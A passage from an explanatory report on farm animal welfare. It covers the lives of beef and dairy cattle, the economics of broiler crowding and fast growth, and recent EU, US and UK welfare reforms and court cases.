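### Ages at slaughter

Cattle can live for about 20 years, but farmers send nearly all of them to slaughter much earlier. The ages below are typical and vary between countries and farms.

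| Animal | Usual age at slaughter | Share of a 20-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Calf raised for white veal | up to 8 months | up to 3% |
| Beef animal fattened on grain | 12 to 22 months | 5 to 9% |
| Dairy cow | 5 to 6 years | 25 to 30% |
| Beef cow that raises calves | 8 to 10 years | 40 to 50% |

Beef cattle are slaughtered at different ages partly because some graze longer than others before fattening. In a US trial of a feed additive, steers (castrated males) spent 184 to 226 days in the feedlot (*Effect of beta-agonist type and timing of Experior feeding*). A steer that enters at seven months and stays that long is 13 or 14 months old at slaughter, but many graze for another six months or more before they enter. *Feedlot Factors Influencing the Incidence of Dark Cutting in Australian Grain-Fed Beef* reports that Australian feedlots kept cattle for 128 days on average, with an average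 of 61 days at one yard and 285 at another.

Dividing the world's 1.5 billion cattle by the 310 million slaughtered each year gives an average life of nearly five years. The true average is lower because some cattle die without reaching a slaughterhouse. It is still well above the age at which feedlot cattle are slaughtered, because the global herd includes breeding cows and many animals kept for milk or ploughing.

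### Beef calves on pasture

Most beef calves are born to suckler cows, which raise calves and are not milked for people. On pasture, a calf drinks its mother's milk, learns to graze, and can play with other calves.

Cattle on pasture also risk hunger, thirst, parasites, mineral deficiencies, heat and predators, according to *Welfare of beef cattle*, an EFSA opinion (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025). Adult cattle can suffer from cold when the weather is wet, windy and below freezing. Farmers can reduce most of these risks with shade, shelter, extra feed and a dry place to lie, but calves on neglected pasture may have none of these protections.

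This stage ends with weaning. Left to themselves, cows wean their calves gradually at 7 to 14 months. European farmers usually wean them between 5 and 11 months, often in one day, so that the cow keeps her weight and goes on producing calves. The calves call, pace and search for their mothers, and they eat and rest less. Some farmers first fit the calf with a nose flap that stops it from sucking, then separate the pair later. This seems to reduce stress, but the flaps can injure the calf's nose. The EFSA panel advised against weaning before six months.

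### Branding, castration and removing horns

Ranchers in parts of North America burn a mark of ownership into calves' hides with a hot iron. The mark matters most where herds mix on open range, and some western US states check brands when cattle are sold. Freeze branding, which uses a very cold iron, is an alternative. Ear tags also identify cattle, but they can fall out and are easier for a thief to remove.

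Farmers castrate many male calves because steers are calmer than bulls and can't make females pregnant. They cut out the testicles, crush the cords that supply them, or cut off their blood supply with a tight band. Nielsen and colleagues advised against bands because the wounds take longer to heal. They recommended castrating calves at between one and eight weeks of age, when wounds are smaller, but found no conclusive evidence that younger calves feel less pain. A local anaesthetic combined with an anti-inflammatory drug relieves pain better than either alone, though probably no combination removes all of it.

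Horned cattle can injure each other and the people who handle them. Disbudding, usually done with a hot iron, destroys a calf's horn buds before they attach to the skull. Dehorning removes horns that have already grown. Farmers can avoid both by breeding cattle that never grow horns, a trait a calf can inherit from just one parent.

### An experiment on disbudding and mood

Neave, Daros and colleagues (2013), in *Pain and Pessimism*, used a judgement-bias test to study how calves feel after disbudding. They taught 17 male dairy calves to touch a video screen with their noses when it showed one colour, red or white, and to leave it alone when it showed the other. Calves got milk for touching the right colour and a minute with no chance to drink for touching the wrong one.

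Once the calves chose reliably, the researchers added three shades between red and white, which brought neither milk nor a penalty. They tested each calf two or three times in the 26 hours before disbudding, then 6 and 22 hours after it. The calves received a sedative and a local anaesthetic for the procedure, but no painkiller for the hours afterwards.

Before disbudding, the calves touched the screen in 92 per cent of trials when the shade was close to the milk colour, 69 per cent when it was halfway, and 23 per cent when it was close to the other colour. After disbudding, these figures fell to about 88, 55 and 12 per cent. Thirteen of the 17 calves touched the ambiguous shades less often, and one touched them more often. They still touched the milk colour 98 per cent of the time, so they had not lost interest in milk or forgotten the task.

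The experiment had no control group that received the drugs without the hot iron, so after-effects of the sedative could explain some of the change. Pain is the more likely cause, because calves shake their heads and flick their ears for up to a day after disbudding, but much less often if they get an anti-inflammatory painkiller.

Later tests support the finding but differ on how long the low mood lasts. In *Pain-Induced Pessimism and Anhedonia*, calves tested 6 hours after disbudding were slower to approach the places most likely to have milk. By 70 hours, they approached the place least likely to have milk faster than they had at the start. *Pessimistic dairy calves are more vulnerable to pain-induced anhedonia* reports that calves showed signs of anhedonia, a reduced interest in rewards, for days. The effect was strongest in calves that were already pessimistic.

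### Transport and arrival at the feedlot

Most cattle in American feedlots were born on other farms. *Management Practices on U.S. Feedlots, 2021* (2024), a national survey by the US Department of Agriculture, reports that 56 per cent of feedlots in 2020 took in at least some cattle born on the premises, but these animals made up only 7 per cent of all cattle placed in feedlots. Another 38 per cent came from sale barns, which auction calves from many farms. Feedlots with room for at least 1,000 cattle made up 5 per cent of the total but held 77 per cent of the animals.

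A calf bought at auction may be separated from its mother, change its diet, ride in a lorry and meet dozens of unfamiliar cattle within days. The animals carry different germs, and stress makes them more likely to get infections, so respiratory disease is common after arrival. US law generally allows hauliers to carry cattle for 28 hours before unloading them for food, water and rest. European rules allow two stretches of 14 hours with at least an hour's rest between them.

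Feedlot staff often give antibiotics to new arrivals before any are visibly ill. In the USDA survey, about 40 per cent of the larger feedlots had injected whole groups.

### Grain, acid and liver abscesses

Cattle have a large stomach chamber, the rumen, where microbes break down grass and other fibrous plants. Microbes ferment grain much faster than grass, and the acid they release can build up. Grain also needs less chewing, so the animal makes less of the saliva that neutralises the acid. The resulting condition, subacute rumen acidosis, is the most common digestive and metabolic disorder in beef cattle, according to Nielsen and colleagues. It can make cattle lame.

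Acid inflames the rumen wall, which lets bacteria enter the blood and reach the liver, where they form abscesses. Liver abscesses typically affect 10 to 50 per cent of the cattle in a group, and sometimes more, according to *Retrospective analysis of illness and liver abscesses in low-risk, crossbred beef cattle*. *A commercial scale evaluation of the effects of post-weaning management system* found them in 37 per cent of ordinary beef steers and 83 per cent of crosses between beef and dairy breeds.

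More fibre greatly reduces liver abscesses. In *Effects of corn silage inclusion in the finishing diet on performance*, researchers fed pens of steers a diet with either 20 or 40 per cent maize silage (the whole chopped plant, fermented). About 52 per cent of the steers on the 20 per cent diet had liver abscesses, compared with 19 per cent on the 40 per cent diet. The steers were Holsteins (the main dairy breed) and Holstein crosses, so the benefit for pure beef cattle could be smaller.

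Feedlots feed cattle large amounts of grain because it makes them gain weight quickly. Many add tylosin, an antibiotic that reduces liver abscesses, without changing the rest of the diet. Cattle with abscesses often look healthy until slaughter, so abscess rates are better evidence of damage from the diet than of how ill the animals feel.

### Heat, mud and deaths

The ground in most feedlots is bare soil. In dry weather it turns to dust, which raises the risk of lung disease. After rain, deep mud makes it hard for cattle to walk or lie down comfortably and increases lameness. Mounds, drainage and bedding help.

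The risk of heat stress rises once the temperature passes about 24 to 26°C, depending on humidity, sun, wind and what the cattle are used to. Cattle lose heat by sweating and panting, and they normally cool down overnight, but humid, still nights prevent this. During a heatwave in June 2022, at least 2,000 cattle died in Kansas. The EFSA panel recommended enough shade for every animal at once and as little handling as possible in hot weather.

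Feedlot deaths have become more common. *Structural change in feedlot cattle death loss rates* reports that the average death rate for steers in a set of Kansas feedlots rose from 0.70 per cent in January 1992 to 1.74 per cent in July 2017. National surveys also found increases between 1999 and 2011. The cattle grew heavier over the same period, but that alone does not show that weight caused the deaths.

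The rate is still low compared with those of other farm animals. If 1.74 per cent of steers die over a 200-day stay, their daily risk of death is about an eighth of that for the Danish broilers described earlier, 2 per cent of which died in the four weeks before slaughter. The steers' annual rate would be about 3 per cent, against 10 per cent or more for breeding sows in recent American figures.

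Death rates do not show how many cattle stay ill for a long time. Feedlots move animals that do not recover to "chronic pens". *Characteristics of cattle in chronic pens at 17 North American feedlots* found that 62 per cent of cattle in these pens eventually reached full market weight, after an average of 418 days in the feedlot. Feedlots sent another 9 per cent to slaughter early, most often because of lung disease or lameness. At the median feedlot, 23 per cent of the cattle in chronic pens died.

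### Beef cattle fattened indoors

European farmers fatten most beef cattle in barns with no outdoor access. Many barns have floors of bare concrete slats, where cattle are more likely to slip, go lame and get skin injuries than on floors bedded with straw. Rubber mats over the slats help, but are still worse than straw.

Each animal has 1.8 to 3.2 square metres in a typical slatted pen and 2.4 to 5.5 in a bedded one. Nielsen and colleagues estimated that cattle in groups of eight need about 13 square metres each. They assumed that all the cattle should be able to lie down at once and that those over 400 kilograms prefer to lie about five metres apart. Both the distance and the space estimate rest on expert judgement. The experts' range for the space needed is 5 to 50 square metres per animal, and even the low end is more than a typical slatted pen provides.

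Some breeds also suffer because of their build. Belgian Blue cattle carry a mutation that gives them extra muscle, and about 90 per cent of calvings among cows with two copies are by caesarean section, because the calves are too big for the birth canal. The panel recommended that farmers stop breeding from animals with two copies.

### High milk yield and the dairy cow's health

A cow produces milk only after she has had a calf. Dairy heifers usually calve for the first time at about two years old. Farmers inseminate them again two or three months later, so a cow is both pregnant and giving milk for much of each year.

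Milk production rises faster after calving than appetite does. A high-yielding cow can't eat enough to cover the energy in her milk, so she burns body fat. If she burns too much, she can develop ketosis, in which by-products of fat build up in her blood and she eats even less. Cows that lose a lot of weight also take longer to become pregnant again, and the fatty pads that cushion their feet become thinner, which contributes to lameness. Farmers feed extra concentrates to provide more energy, but these can cause rumen acidosis in dairy cows too.

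Mastitis is an inflammation of the udder, usually caused by bacteria that enter through the teat. The visible form is painful. High-yielding cows are generally more prone to mastitis, but bedding, hygiene and milking practices also strongly affect the risk.

According to a summary by the campaign group Compassion in World Farming, an earlier EFSA opinion identified breeding for high milk yield as the major factor in the poor welfare of dairy cows and called for cows to be bred for robustness. The Cattle Site's *EFSA Advises on Welfare of Dairy Cows*, a trade press report, likewise says the panel wanted breeders to select for fertility, longevity and resistance to lameness and mastitis.

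For EFSA's newer opinion, *Welfare of dairy cows*, Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2023) looked for farm records that could identify herds with poor welfare, but they could not derive a useful link between welfare and records such as milk yield or herd size. This does not contradict the earlier opinion. A skilled farmer can get both more milk and better health from the same type of cow, so comparing farms can hide harm that selective breeding has done to the whole breed.

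Farmers cull cows mostly for infertility and udder disease, and less often for lameness or low production. A cow that first calves at two and leaves the herd at five has been milked for about three years. Culling can end a sick cow's suffering, but she may first have to travel to slaughter. The 2025 beef opinion called for research on how cows with various illnesses cope with the journey.

### Where dairy cows live

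Most dairy cows in the European Union live in cubicle barns, where they walk freely between feed and rows of individual lying places. Others have a shared bedded area. In tie-stalls, a chain or collar holds each cow in one place, where she eats, sleeps and is often milked. In national figures, about 12 per cent of German cows and 3 per cent of Danish cows were kept in tie-stalls, compared with 87 per cent of cows in the Polish region of Wielkopolska. Denmark plans to ban tethering in 2027.

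Tied cows can't walk, groom themselves properly, or choose their company. In one study, cows let out for an hour a day socialised as much in that hour as loose cows did in a whole day, which suggests they had missed socialising. The 2023 panel found year-round tethering the most restrictive of the systems it compared and pasture the least restrictive, and it recommended against housing cows permanently in tie-stalls.

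The evidence on disease is less clear. *Protection of Dairy Cattle in the EU* cites an earlier EFSA conclusion that cows with no grazing have a higher risk of lameness, mastitis and several other diseases. It also cites a review from Northern Ireland that found less lameness and mastitis and fewer deaths on pasture. In 2023, Nielsen and colleagues found no housing system that was consistently better for lameness, mastitis or metabolic disease, though they did find more lameness in cubicles with thin bedding than on pasture. Many of the studies were small or did not separate the effects of housing from those of care. Pasture probably lowers some health risks on average, but cows in a well-run barn can be healthier than cows on a badly run pasture.

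Grazing has declined in several European countries since about the 1990s. One reason is that fresh grass doesn't contain enough energy for the highest-yielding cows, according to *Comparison between the Behavior of Low-Yield Holstein-Friesian and Brown Swiss Cows*. Ireland and New Zealand, where grazing is central to dairying, breed cows to suit it. Several Nordic countries require farmers to let cows graze for part of the year, according to *The Influence of Different Types of Outdoor Access on Dairy Cattle Behavior*.

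### How hard cows push to reach pasture

Fewer than 5 per cent of the 10 million milking cows in the United States have access to pasture in the grazing season. To find out how much cows want it, von Keyserlingk, Cestari and colleagues had 22 pregnant Holsteins push open a weighted gate (*Dairy cows value access to pasture as highly as fresh feed*, 2017).

The first reward was fresh feed, offered from an hour and a half after milking, when cows are keen to eat. The researchers put 7 kilograms of weight on the gate at first and added 7 more each day until a cow failed to open it in two consecutive sessions. They then repeated the procedure with a gate that led to pasture. This time the cows also had fresh feed inside the barn, so they did not need to go out for food.

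The cows pushed an average maximum of 37 kilograms to reach feed and 31 to reach pasture, a difference that could be due to chance. Fifty-nine per cent pushed at least as hard for pasture as for feed. The cows pushed harder for pasture after the evening milking (29 kilograms) than after the morning one (24 kilograms), perhaps because the days were hot.

The title goes a little further than the data, since a test with so few cows could miss a modest preference for feed. The cows had also gone without food for only a short time, and would presumably push harder for it after a day without it. All of them did the feed test first, so practice or boredom with the gate could have affected the second test. Even so, cows that had just been milked and had a full trough beside them worked hard to get outside, which is hard to explain if they care little about pasture.

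### Separating calves from their mothers

Most dairy farmers take the calf away within a day of birth, which leaves more milk to sell and makes it easier to check that the calf has drunk colostrum, the antibody-rich first milk. Early separation may also reduce the spread of disease from cow to calf. *Calf health from birth to weaning* reports that vets who support the practice mostly do so for the calf's health. Some farmers also argue that it is kinder to separate the pair before they bond.

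The argument that early separation is kinder has some support. Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare of calves*, found that calves show little or no distress if they are separated from their mothers shortly after birth. The bond forms by about day four, and separation is most distressing from then until 6 to 10 weeks of age. *Separation from the Dam Causes Negative Judgement Bias in Dairy Calves* reports that calves responded more pessimistically to ambiguous signals for at least two and a half days after losing their mothers. Their companions, pen and milk supply stayed the same, so the loss of the mother was probably the cause.

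But a calf that never bonds with its mother also misses the benefits of her care. The panel found that a few hours together make a calf more vigorous, four days improve its growth, two weeks reduce diarrhoea, and twelve weeks improve its social skills. It had little evidence about the period between three and eight weeks or about how separation affects the cow.

*Behavioral responses to cow and calf separation* calls the evidence on how separation affects health inconclusive. Panahi, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Partial Cow–Calf Contact and Social Companions on Health, Performance*, gave calves five hours a day with their mothers in winter. Compared with calves without their mothers, these calves showed fewer signs of stress before weaning and grew better afterward, but had more health problems in the cold.

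The EFSA panel recommended keeping the calf with its mother for at least a day, then housing it with another calf. In the longer run, it wants calves to stay with their mothers until weaning. Early separation avoids the worst distress but gives up most of the benefits of contact with the mother. Waiting until weaning keeps those benefits and postpones the separation to an age when calves may cope better, though nobody knows exactly when their distress starts to decline.

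Farmers can improve life for separated calves without changing the age of separation. Many feed them too little milk, and many keep them alone. The panel recommended feeding calves about a fifth of their body weight in milk each day for at least four weeks, which is 8 kilograms a day for a 40-kilogram calf. It found that calves in groups of two or three had about as much lung disease as calves kept alone, while those in groups of 12 or more had considerably more.

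### What happens to male dairy calves

About half of calves are male, and dairy breeds put on less muscle than beef breeds, so male dairy calves are worth little. Farmers kill some soon after birth and sell others for veal or beef. They can reduce the number of male dairy calves born by using semen sorted to produce females. They can also breed some cows to beef bulls, but the resulting crossbred steers have high rates of liver abscesses in feedlots.

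Calves raised for white veal live for up to eight months on a diet low in iron, because pale meat sells for more. Iron deficiency causes anaemia, which when severe weakens the immune system and slows growth. EU law sets a minimum haemoglobin level of 4.5 millimoles per litre, and Nielsen and colleagues recommended avoiding levels below 5.3. Limited evidence suggests that calves near the legal minimum grow less, and even at 5.3 they strain more during exercise than calves with normal levels.

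White veal calves also get little fibre. The panel estimated that a calf on a typical restricted amount chews the cud for five and a half hours less each day than one with unlimited fibre. Some calves repeatedly roll their tongues instead. Calves may live alone until they are eight weeks old, and then in groups at the legal minimum of about 1.8 square metres each. The panel thought they would each need 20 square metres to play as much as they would like.

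### Grazing and confinement compared

For beef cattle, the balance between confinement and pasture depends partly on whether one counts animals or time. A steer that enters a feedlot at seven months and stays for 200 days spends about half its life there. But its mother also has to live for about a year to produce each calf, and when her year is added to the calf's 14 months, the feedlot accounts for only about a quarter of the total time. Where the cow herd grazes all year, the other three-quarters are on pasture, even though most American cattle pass through intensive confinement.

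Suckler cows and their young calves seem to have the best lives of any large group of farmed cattle, provided that their pasture has enough food, water and shelter. But the cows are separated from their calves at weaning almost every year, and the calves may be castrated, branded or disbudded without pain relief. Welfare is worse during fattening, especially for cattle kept on crowded slatted floors or fed a heavy grain diet. Bare feedlots give cattle more room than slatted barns but expose them to mud and heat.

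For dairy cows, pasture relieves the harms of confinement, such as hard floors and lack of movement, more reliably than it relieves mastitis or the energy shortage after calving. Tied cows gain most from being let out, because tethering restricts almost everything they do. Grazing makes less difference to calves, because farmers with grazing herds also commonly take them from their mothers within 24 hours of birth and rear them by hand, indoors or on grass.

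## How costs shape farm conditions, and what reforms have changed

Many of the problems of broilers, pigs and cattle have known remedies, such as slower-growing breeds, straw and more space. Most of these cost money, and a farmer who spends more than competitors to produce the same meat may go out of business.

### Why crowding can pay

A farmer pays for a shed, its heating and much of its labour whether or not the shed is full. Adding birds spreads those costs over more meat. It can also make life worse for the birds already there, but the farmer loses money only if they then grow less, die more often or sell for less. For one flock:

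profit per square metre = birds × (survival rate × weight × price − cost per bird) − shed cost

The table compares two sheds, using prices and death rates invented to show the arithmetic. Each bird reaches 2.5 kilograms and sells for €1.10 per kilogram. Each chick costs €2.10 to buy, feed and look after, and each square metre of shed costs €5 per flock.

| Per square metre, one flock | Roomier shed | Crowded shed |
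|---|---|---|
| Chicks at the start | 12 | 16 |
| Share that die | 3% | 5% |
| Deaths | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Live weight sold | 29.1 kg | 38.0 kg |
| Sales | €32.01 | €41.80 |
| Cost of the birds | €25.20 | €33.60 |
| Cost of the shed | €5.00 | €5.00 |
| Profit | €1.81 | €3.20 |

The crowded shed earns 77 per cent more than the roomier one, although more than twice as many birds die in it. Each chick contributes 51 cents towards the shed and profit instead of 57, but there are more chicks. The crowded shed would earn less only if its death rate rose above 8 per cent. *Differences and variation in welfare performance of broiler flocks* puts conventional European farming at 38 kilograms per square metre or more, so the crowded shed's density is not extreme.

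Competition makes it hard for a single farmer to choose the roomier shed. The crowded farm breaks even at a price of about €1.02 per kilogram and the roomier farm at about €1.04. If enough farmers crowd their birds and the price settles at €1.02, the roomier farm loses about 50 cents per square metre on every flock. A shopper would pay only 2 cents more per kilogram, but that difference can decide which farm survives. The roomier farm needs buyers who will pay the extra or a rule that also applies to its competitors.

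Fast growth is profitable for a similar reason. According to *A comparison of fast growing broiler chickens with a slower-growing breed type*, a broiler can now reach 2.5 kilograms in 38 days, compared with 63 days in the 1960s. With two weeks to clean the shed between flocks, a farmer can raise about seven flocks a year if the birds need 38 days, but only about five if they need 56. The same shed then yields about a quarter less meat a year, even if the farmer keeps just as many birds in it.

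### Where profit and welfare agree

Farmers lose money when many animals die or fall seriously ill. In the example, a bird that dies on its last day has already eaten nearly all its feed and costs the farmer €2.75 in lost sales. Cutting deaths in the crowded shed by one percentage point would raise profit by about 14 per cent. This gives farmers a strong reason to vaccinate, keep water clean and stop sheds from overheating. Severe skin burns and bruises can also cost them money, because damaged carcasses sell for less.

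But healthier flocks are not always more profitable. *Broiler flocks in production systems with slower-growing breeds and reduced stocking density*, a Dutch study, found that flocks in such systems needed fewer antibiotic treatments and had lower mortality. In another trial, *Slow and steady wins the race*, slower-growing birds walked better and died less often but did worse on most measures of production. The savings from fewer deaths did not make up for the slower growth.

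Farmers have little financial reason to prevent suffering that doesn't reduce output. A mildly lame broiler that can still reach the feeder, for example, keeps gaining weight. Some suffering raises income. Hunger keeps broiler breeders fertile, and a shortage of iron produces the pale veal that sells for more. In these cases, managing the farm more profitably won't help the animals.

### Techniques that made dense confinement workable

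Before the 1920s, chickens kept indoors for long periods often developed rickets, which weakened and bent their legs. Without sunlight, their skin made too little vitamin D to build bone. In the early 1920s, Edwin Hart, Harry Steenbock and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin showed that cod liver oil or suitable light could prevent the condition. In 1924 Steenbock reported that ultraviolet light could also add vitamin D to food. With the vitamin in their feed, chickens could live indoors all year.

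Commercial broiler farming in the United States began at about the same time. In 1923 a hatchery sent Cecile Steele, a Delaware farmer, 500 chicks instead of the 50 she had ordered. She raised them for meat, made a profit, and within three years had a barn for 10,000. American farmers produced 34 million broilers in 1934 and 631 million in 1950, according to the US Department of Agriculture.

Infections spread easily among thousands of birds on one floor. Coccidiosis, a gut disease, spreads through droppings, and from 1948 farmers could control it with a drug, sulfaquinoxaline, mixed into feed. Also in 1948, Stephen Hitchner and E. P. Johnson described a mild strain of the Newcastle disease virus that could serve as a vaccine against the deadly strains. Marek's disease, a herpesvirus infection that causes tumours and paralysis, became a serious threat as flocks grew. In 1970 William Okazaki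 and colleagues showed that a related turkey virus protected chickens from it, and American farmers had a commercial vaccine by 1971. Vaccinated birds can still catch and spread Marek's virus, so a farmer who stopped vaccinating would soon risk an outbreak.

Farmers have used antibiotics to speed growth as well as to treat disease. In 1950 Robert Stokstad and Thomas Jukes of the American drug company Lederle Laboratories reported that chicks grew faster on feed containing residues from the manufacture of the antibiotic chlortetracycline. American regulators allowed antibiotics in feed without a prescription from 1951. The extra growth tended to be largest in dirty housing, and in a 1963 experiment Marie Coates and colleagues found none in germ-free chicks. The drugs therefore seem to have worked partly by reducing the cost of poor hygiene to farmers. The EU banned antibiotics as growth promoters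 in 2006, and the United States ended this use of medically important ones in 2017. Dense farming continued in both places, which suggests that vaccines, other drugs and better hygiene could by then largely replace them.

Slaughterhouses also had to handle far more birds. Until the 1940s, American plants usually sold chickens plucked but not gutted. According to the National Chicken Council, an industry body, in 1942 a plant in Illinois became the first to win government approval for gutting birds on a moving line. Plucking machines with rubber fingers spread around the same time. Machines work best on birds of the same size, so processors had reason to want large flocks of one breed and age.

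### The price of slower growth and more space

In *Nature Food*, Schuck-Paim, Alonso and colleagues (2025) estimated what slower-growing broilers cost and how much pain they avoid. *The Welfare Footprint Framework can help balance animal welfare* examined farms that meet the European Chicken Commitment, as campaigners in continental Europe call the Better Chicken Commitment. It used an estimate of at least 33 hours of intense pain avoided per bird from the Welfare Footprint Institute, where some of the researchers work.

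Accounts of the cost differ. The Stockholm Environment Institute, which employs another of the researchers, says that each extra dollar spent per kilogram of meat saves 15 to 100 hours of intense pain. Sentient's *Raising Slower Growing Chickens Could Reduce Their Suffering for a Lower Cost* reports a saving of 15 to 100 hours per bird, for about a dollar more per kilogram. The second version is hard to reconcile with a minimum of 33 hours per bird. The first fits better. A 2.5-kilogram broiler yields about 1.8 kilograms of meat, so 33 hours per bird is about 18 hours per kilogram. Saving 15 to 100 hours per dollar would then mean an extra cost of $0.18 to $1.20 per kilogram. All of these figures depend on the reliability of the pain estimate.

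Slower-growing birds also eat more over their longer lives. Sentient puts the increase in greenhouse gas emissions at about 1 kilogram of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilogram of chicken. It also cites a 2022 study, which found that keeping slower-growing birds in conventional American sheds would take 20 to 31 per cent more land, and keeping them on pasture 44 to 60 per cent more. Kate Hartcher, one of the Nature Food researchers, argues that lower mortality and fewer damaged carcasses would offset some of the emissions. Eating less chicken would offset them too, and higher prices might lead people to do so.

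On the day EFSA advised keeping no more than 11 kilograms of broilers per square metre, three European trade bodies representing breeders, poultry processors and farmers warned that the limit would cut the number of birds in a barn by 72 per cent. In *EFSA Scientific Opinion on broilers on farms*, EFFAB, AVEC and Copa-Cogeca (2023) also predicted closures, much higher prices, and more imports from Ukraine, Brazil and Thailand.

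The arithmetic is correct for a barn that now holds about 39 kilograms per square metre. The cut would be 67 per cent from the EU's basic limit of 33 kilograms. It applies to each barn, not to the total number of birds, which would also depend on how many barns farmers built and how much chicken people bought. Farmers would need about three and a half times as much floor space to produce the same amount of meat at the same speed. EFSA did not weigh this cost because the European Commission had asked it only about welfare, as the trade bodies acknowledged. Their worry about imports is reasonable, since a rule that binds only European farmers would leave foreign competitors free to crowd their birds.

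### The European Union's unfinished reform

The EU has banned bare cages for laying hens since 2012 but still allows "enriched" ones, which have a perch, a nest area and slightly more room. In 2018 campaigners registered End the Cage Age as a European citizens' initiative, a formal petition that the Commission must answer if it attracts a million signatures. The petition gathered about 1.4 million. In June 2021 the Commission promised that by the end of 2023 it would propose a ban on cages for all the species the petition covered, but it missed the deadline and set no new one.

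The organisers sued in 2024. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had breached the principle of good administration, according to The Brussels Times' *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'*. The Commission must publish a timetable as long as it intends to act on the petition. UA.News' *EU court finds Commission inactive on cage ban*, which relays a Politico report, says that the court set no date and that the Commission could avoid the duty by withdrawing its promise. Compassion in World Farming says the Commission has confirmed in a letter that it does not plan to withdraw it.

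By then the Commission had already revived part of the reform. Its Livestock Strategy of July 2026 promised proposals on hens and broilers by the end of the year and on pigs in 2027, but the strategy creates no legal duties. A draft of the first proposal leaked in November, and FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* reports its main terms:

- Egg farmers could keep existing cages for 12 years after the law takes effect, perhaps until 2040. New or refurbished units would have to be cage-free within a year.
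- Hatcheries would have five years to stop routinely killing day-old male chicks, about 330 million a year, or ten if they export chicks outside the EU. Most would have to test the sex of embryos before hatching.
- Imported poultry products would have to meet comparable welfare standards.

The Commission planned to present the proposal on 9 December 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on it, which can take a long time. In July, they had still not agreed on the Commission's earlier proposal on transporting animals, according to Lrytas' *Briuselis kyla į kovą prieš viščiukų žudymą ir narvus* (2026).

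About 135 million hens, 34.5 per cent of the EU flock, still live in enriched cages. Infobae's *Adiós a las gallinas enjauladas* (2026) reports industry estimates of €10 billion or more to replace the cages. The leaked draft estimates an extra cost of 0.3 cents per egg, including 0.1 cents for sparing male chicks, and a rise in egg prices of about 0.53 per cent. The two estimates are closer than they look. If every EU hen lays 300 eggs a year, €10 billion comes to 0.7 cents per egg over 12 years, or less than 0.4 cents over 25 years. Interest and higher running costs would add to this.

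The draft cage ban would do little for broilers, since hardly any of them live in cages. Campaigners quoted in Agroinformacion's *Se filtra la propuesta para prohibir las jaulas para gallinas* complain that it does not address crowding or fast-growing breeds. EU farmers raise about 6 billion broilers a year, so the reform would miss most of the animals and many of their worst problems.

Industry has also had more access to the people drafting the rules. Between December 2024 and March 2026, two EU commissioners and their staff declared 46 meetings on animal welfare with industry representatives and seven with welfare groups, according to a count by the campaign group Animal Equality reported in Fanpage's *Allevamento in gabbia, una nuova bozza a livello europeo* (2026). The count does not show what anyone said or whether the meetings changed the proposals.

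### Proposition 12 and the attempts to undo it

In the United States, the strongest farm welfare laws have come from state ballots. Massachusetts voters approved Question 3 in 2016 with nearly 80 per cent in favour. California's Proposition 12 passed in 2018 with more than 7.5 million votes, or 63 per cent, according to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*. The California law sets minimum space for breeding pigs, laying hens and veal calves. Each breeding pig must have at least 24 square feet (2.2 square metres) and be able to turn around.

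The law also bans the sale of products from animals kept in worse conditions, wherever the farm is. Without that rule, shops could have replaced Californian eggs and pork with cheaper products from other states. The rule matters most for pork, because nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from elsewhere. But the law permits farrowing crates from five days before the expected birth until the piglets are weaned, and it does not cover cooked or minced pork.

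Pork producers argued that California's law in effect regulated farms in other states, which they said the US Constitution forbids. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. The law held California's own farmers to the same standard as everyone else, and a majority did not accept higher costs for producers elsewhere as grounds for striking it down.

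The producers then turned to Congress. Republican members introduced the Ending Agricultural Trade Suppression (EATS) Act in 2023 and a narrower version, the Save Our Bacon Act, in 2025. Both would stop states from applying their housing standards to meat from other states. In April 2026 the House voted 224 to 200 to pass a farm bill that included the measure, according to Straight Arrow News' *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power*. The Republican chairman of the Senate's agriculture committee left it out of his draft because he doubted that any Democrat would vote for it. In September the committee sent the bill to the full Senate without the measure, though senators could still add it back, according to Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026).

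The pork industry cites a North Dakota State University study that found prices of the covered products rose by nearly 20 per cent in California. Opponents reply that about 27 per cent of producers already comply, according to US government data, and that the market has not been seriously disrupted. Both claims may be true, since prices can rise while products remain easy to find. The American Veterinary Medical Association supports the federal override, arguing that the Californian rules lack a scientific basis and limit vets' flexibility. EFSA's panel, by contrast, recommended keeping sows in groups.

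### Fast-growing chickens in Britain

For years, English law has let farmers keep animals only if it is reasonable to expect, from the animals' genes or physical traits, that farming won't harm their health or welfare. This rule might seem to forbid fast-growing broilers, and The Humane League UK, a campaign group, took the government to court for tolerating them. The High Court rejected the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal did so in December 2024. The judges reviewed whether the government's approach was lawful and did not decide whether any particular farm had broken the rule. FarmingUK's *Fast-growing breed row erupts after firms quit Better Chicken Commitment* reports that the government now supports only voluntary moves away from fast-growing breeds.

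The main voluntary scheme is the Better Chicken Commitment. More than 410 companies in Europe have signed it, most promising to meet its standards on breed, space, light, enrichment and slaughter by 2026. Compassion in World Farming tracks the 107 most influential of them, and Poultry World's *European ChickenTrack 2025* summarises the latest results.

| Progress among the 107 companies | Number |
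|---|---|
| Published figures on their progress | 76 |
| Had moved less than 10 per cent of their chicken to slower-growing breeds | 36 |
| Of those 36, had moved none | 17 |
| Had moved more than half | 9 |
| Met every standard | 3 |

The three are the British supermarket Waitrose and the Norwegian companies REMA 1000 and Norsk Kylling. Waitrose raised its share of slower-growing birds from 14 to 100 per cent in one year, so a large buyer can switch quickly if it decides to pay. But companies that publish no data are unlikely to be doing better than those that publish data.

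In February 2026 eight restaurant groups that own or franchise 18 British brands, including KFC, Burger King and Nando's, left the scheme. KFC had already dropped its promise to use slower-growing breeds in 2024, according to Eastern Eye's *KFC, Burger King and Nando's drop better chicken sourcing plans*. The groups formed the Sustainable Chicken Forum, which does not require these breeds. They said that slower-growing birds produce more emissions and that British farmers don't raise enough of them. These breeds do make up only about 5 per cent of British production, but farmers have little reason to raise more until large buyers commit to paying for them, as these companies had promised to do.

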